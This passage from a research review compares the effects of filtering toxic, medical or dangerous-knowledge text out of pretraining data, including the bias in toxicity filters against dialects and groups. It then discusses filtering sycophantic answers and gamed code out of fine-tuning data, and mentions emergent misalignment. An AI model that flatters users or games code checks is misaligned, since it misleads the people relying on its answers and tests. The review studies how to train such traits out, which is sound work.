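A toxicity filter also deletes harmless text that its classifier scores as toxic. Welbl and colleagues studied how this affects different groups, using much stricter thresholds than Longpre and colleagues. Removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 left 85%, 57% or 22% of C4, respectively. They then measured each model's loss on various kinds of text, where a lower loss means better prediction.

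The middle threshold removed 43% of the documents but raised the loss on the least toxic documents only from 2.30 to 2.32. The strictest threshold raised it to 2.47, and the model predicted C4 overall about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and its loss on toxic documents rose from 2.62 to 3.52.

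Filtering increased the loss more on text about women and ethnic minorities than on other text. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, with a loss of 3.41 for both. The filtered model was worse at predicting the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after.

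The results for dialect were similar. Perspective API is more likely to classify tweets as toxic if they are in African-American English than if they are in white-aligned English. The African-American English tweets were already harder for the unfiltered model to predict (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Only 0.07% of C4's documents were in this dialect. Welbl and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues also found in 2021 that reducing toxicity harmed predictions of African-American English more than predictions of white-aligned English.

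The classifier's errors also distorted the evaluation. Of the most strictly filtered model's texts that Perspective API scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human readers judged most of the highest-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. So a developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the automatic score might have removed more text about gay people without making the model less abusive.

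These results are from 2021, and a less biased classifier should do less damage. But average loss can understate the problem. Welbl and colleagues show that filtering a model's outputs may raise the loss very little even if the model stops writing about a group altogether. They suspect that average loss can also miss similar harm from filtering training data.

### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

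In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the bad text and labelled it. In their method, conditional training, a classifier scores each sentence or line of code, and the score determines whether a "good" or "bad" marker is placed before it. The model learns from both kinds of text. When the model is used, the developer starts every answer with the "good" marker. Inoculation prompting uses a similar principle.

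Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering on three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the usual style rules. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they repeated the remaining documents several times to reach the same number of tokens, so differences in the results are not due to shorter training.

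Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and filtering was the best or second-best method on every task. But filtering appeared to reduce the model's abilities more. Korbak and colleagues treated a model's difference from GPT-3 (or from a related coding model) as a sign of lost ability, and filtering produced the largest difference of any method on the personal information and code style tasks.

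Difference from GPT-3 is a questionable measure of lost ability. GPT-3 trained on ordinary text, which contains names and addresses, so a model that has learned to avoid them will differ from it even if it is just as capable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Filtering did better on HumanEval, where only the filtered model matched ordinary training when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training scored lower.

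Labelling was still the better method for ordinary language. The conditionally trained models did about as well as ordinary ones on a passage comprehension test and after fine-tuning on a set of language tasks. Labelling depends on a good classifier as much as filtering does, but a false positive does less harm because the model still learns from the text.

### Removing a subject instead of a tone

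Recent pretraining filters often target dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. A subject like this is easier to remove without losing other text because it has its own vocabulary, whereas toxicity is a way of writing that can appear in text about anything.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and tried to remove medical ability while keeping everything else, including biology. They compared three filters:

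- A document filter deletes every page that its classifier considers medical.
- Token masking excludes only the medical words from the loss.
- Token removal also replaces the medical words with a placeholder, so the model can't read them.

If an article on water-saving farming mentions food poisoning in one clause, a token filter can hide just that clause, whereas a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods at a range of thresholds on models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently did less harm to the models' ability in biology.

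The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable loss on questions about other sciences or the humanities, although token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology. Token filtering was much more thorough than document filtering. An unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, and the document-filtered model with about one thirtieth.

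*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) filtered out documents containing actual dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text was ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

#### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering a topic out of pretraining data makes a model harder to teach to refuse questions about it, as would be expected if recognising a topic requires having learned about it. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The models with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Token masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering.

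With the document filter, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse in general. Whether a filtered model can learn to refuse only health questions therefore depends on how the filter works.

Rathi and Radford argue that their success with token removal does not contradict the findings about toxic text. A model trained without medical words can recognise medical text just by separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text consists mostly of words that also appear in the model's harmless training data, so recognising it requires finer distinctions. Their probes support this explanation. The filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

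### How far the comparison with fine-tuning holds

Sycophancy and gamed code are more like toxicity than like medicine. Flattery uses ordinary words, and a gamed function uses ordinary Python, so the model can't identify them by their unfamiliarity. The toxicity studies are therefore the better guide to filtering traits, but they differ from fine-tuning in important ways. The table shows where researchers have measured an effect at each stage and where it has to be inferred:

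| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data removed | Measured | Measured |
| Effect of earlier exposure | Measured in part | Mostly inferred |
| Overlap of skill and trait | Measured | Measured |
| Detector errors | Measured, including who is affected | Error rates measured, who is affected unknown |
| Weaker recognition | Measured | Inferred |
| Repair by later training | Measured in part | Mostly inferred |

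In both pretraining and fine-tuning, the share of data removed is a poor guide to the loss in performance. Improta and colleagues deleted 6% of their fine-tuning functions with no measurable loss of correctness, while removing the books from the Pile, 7% of the dataset, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. The two stages differ in how much data remains after filtering. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter left 78 million documents, and they saw no sign of overfitting. The clean 5% in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments was 250 examples, and repeating them about twenty times made many of one model's answers unusable.

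The largest difference between the two stages is probably that a model has usually read about a behaviour at length before fine-tuning begins. Filtering fine-tuning data therefore shouldn't be expected to have effects of the same size as removing toxic or medical text from pretraining data. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have filtered the same trait from each stage separately and compared the models. The exception is when the developer filtered the pretraining data as well, because the examples deleted from the fine-tuning set may then be the first clear ones the model would have seen.

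The comparison holds best when a useful skill and an unwanted trait appear in the same text. Removing a whole document also removes the good text in it, just as removing a whole fine-tuning example also removes the task skill its answer demonstrates. Researchers have measured both losses. Filtering individual tokens instead is a less well tested remedy, because the evidence for it comes from pretraining and from a subject with a distinctive vocabulary.

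Rathi and Radford also found evidence that a model learns something from reading masked words. When they fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the masked model needed about a quarter as much text as the token-removal model to catch up with the unfiltered one. Masking a vulnerable database query during fine-tuning could likewise leave the model with some tendency to write one. Replacing the query with a placeholder would avoid this, but it would also remove context that helps the model learn the surrounding code.

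Detector errors are common at both stages, but only the pretraining studies show which groups they harm. A sycophancy detector might well make more mistakes with some dialects or cultures, for instance where polite answers usually begin with praise. If a dialect appeared in a fine-tuning set as rarely as African-American English does in C4, a set of 10,000 examples would contain about seven, and a few false positives could remove most of them. The model would still understand the dialect from pretraining, so the likely harm is worse responses to people who use it. None of the trait-filter studies considered here has tested this.

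Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at recognising it in the experiments, but that is weak evidence that filtering fine-tuning data has the same effect. Web pages that contain abuse often also contain people objecting to it, so a pretraining filter can remove the criticism along with the abuse. An unlabelled bad answer in a fine-tuning set comes with no such criticism, so deleting it probably harms recognition less.

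Later training only partly made up for what was missed in pretraining. Models that Longpre and colleagues pretrained on filtered text were still worse at recognising toxicity after 10,000 updates on labelled examples. Korbak and colleagues similarly found that introducing their labels late in training reduced unwanted text less than using them from the start.

There is less evidence on repair after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to suppress emergent misalignment, but this removed an unwanted behaviour rather than restoring a lost skill. A loss from fine-tuning should still be easier to undo, because the developer can return to the pretrained model, restore the deleted examples or write better ones, and fine-tune again. Undoing a pretraining filter could mean retraining the model from scratch.
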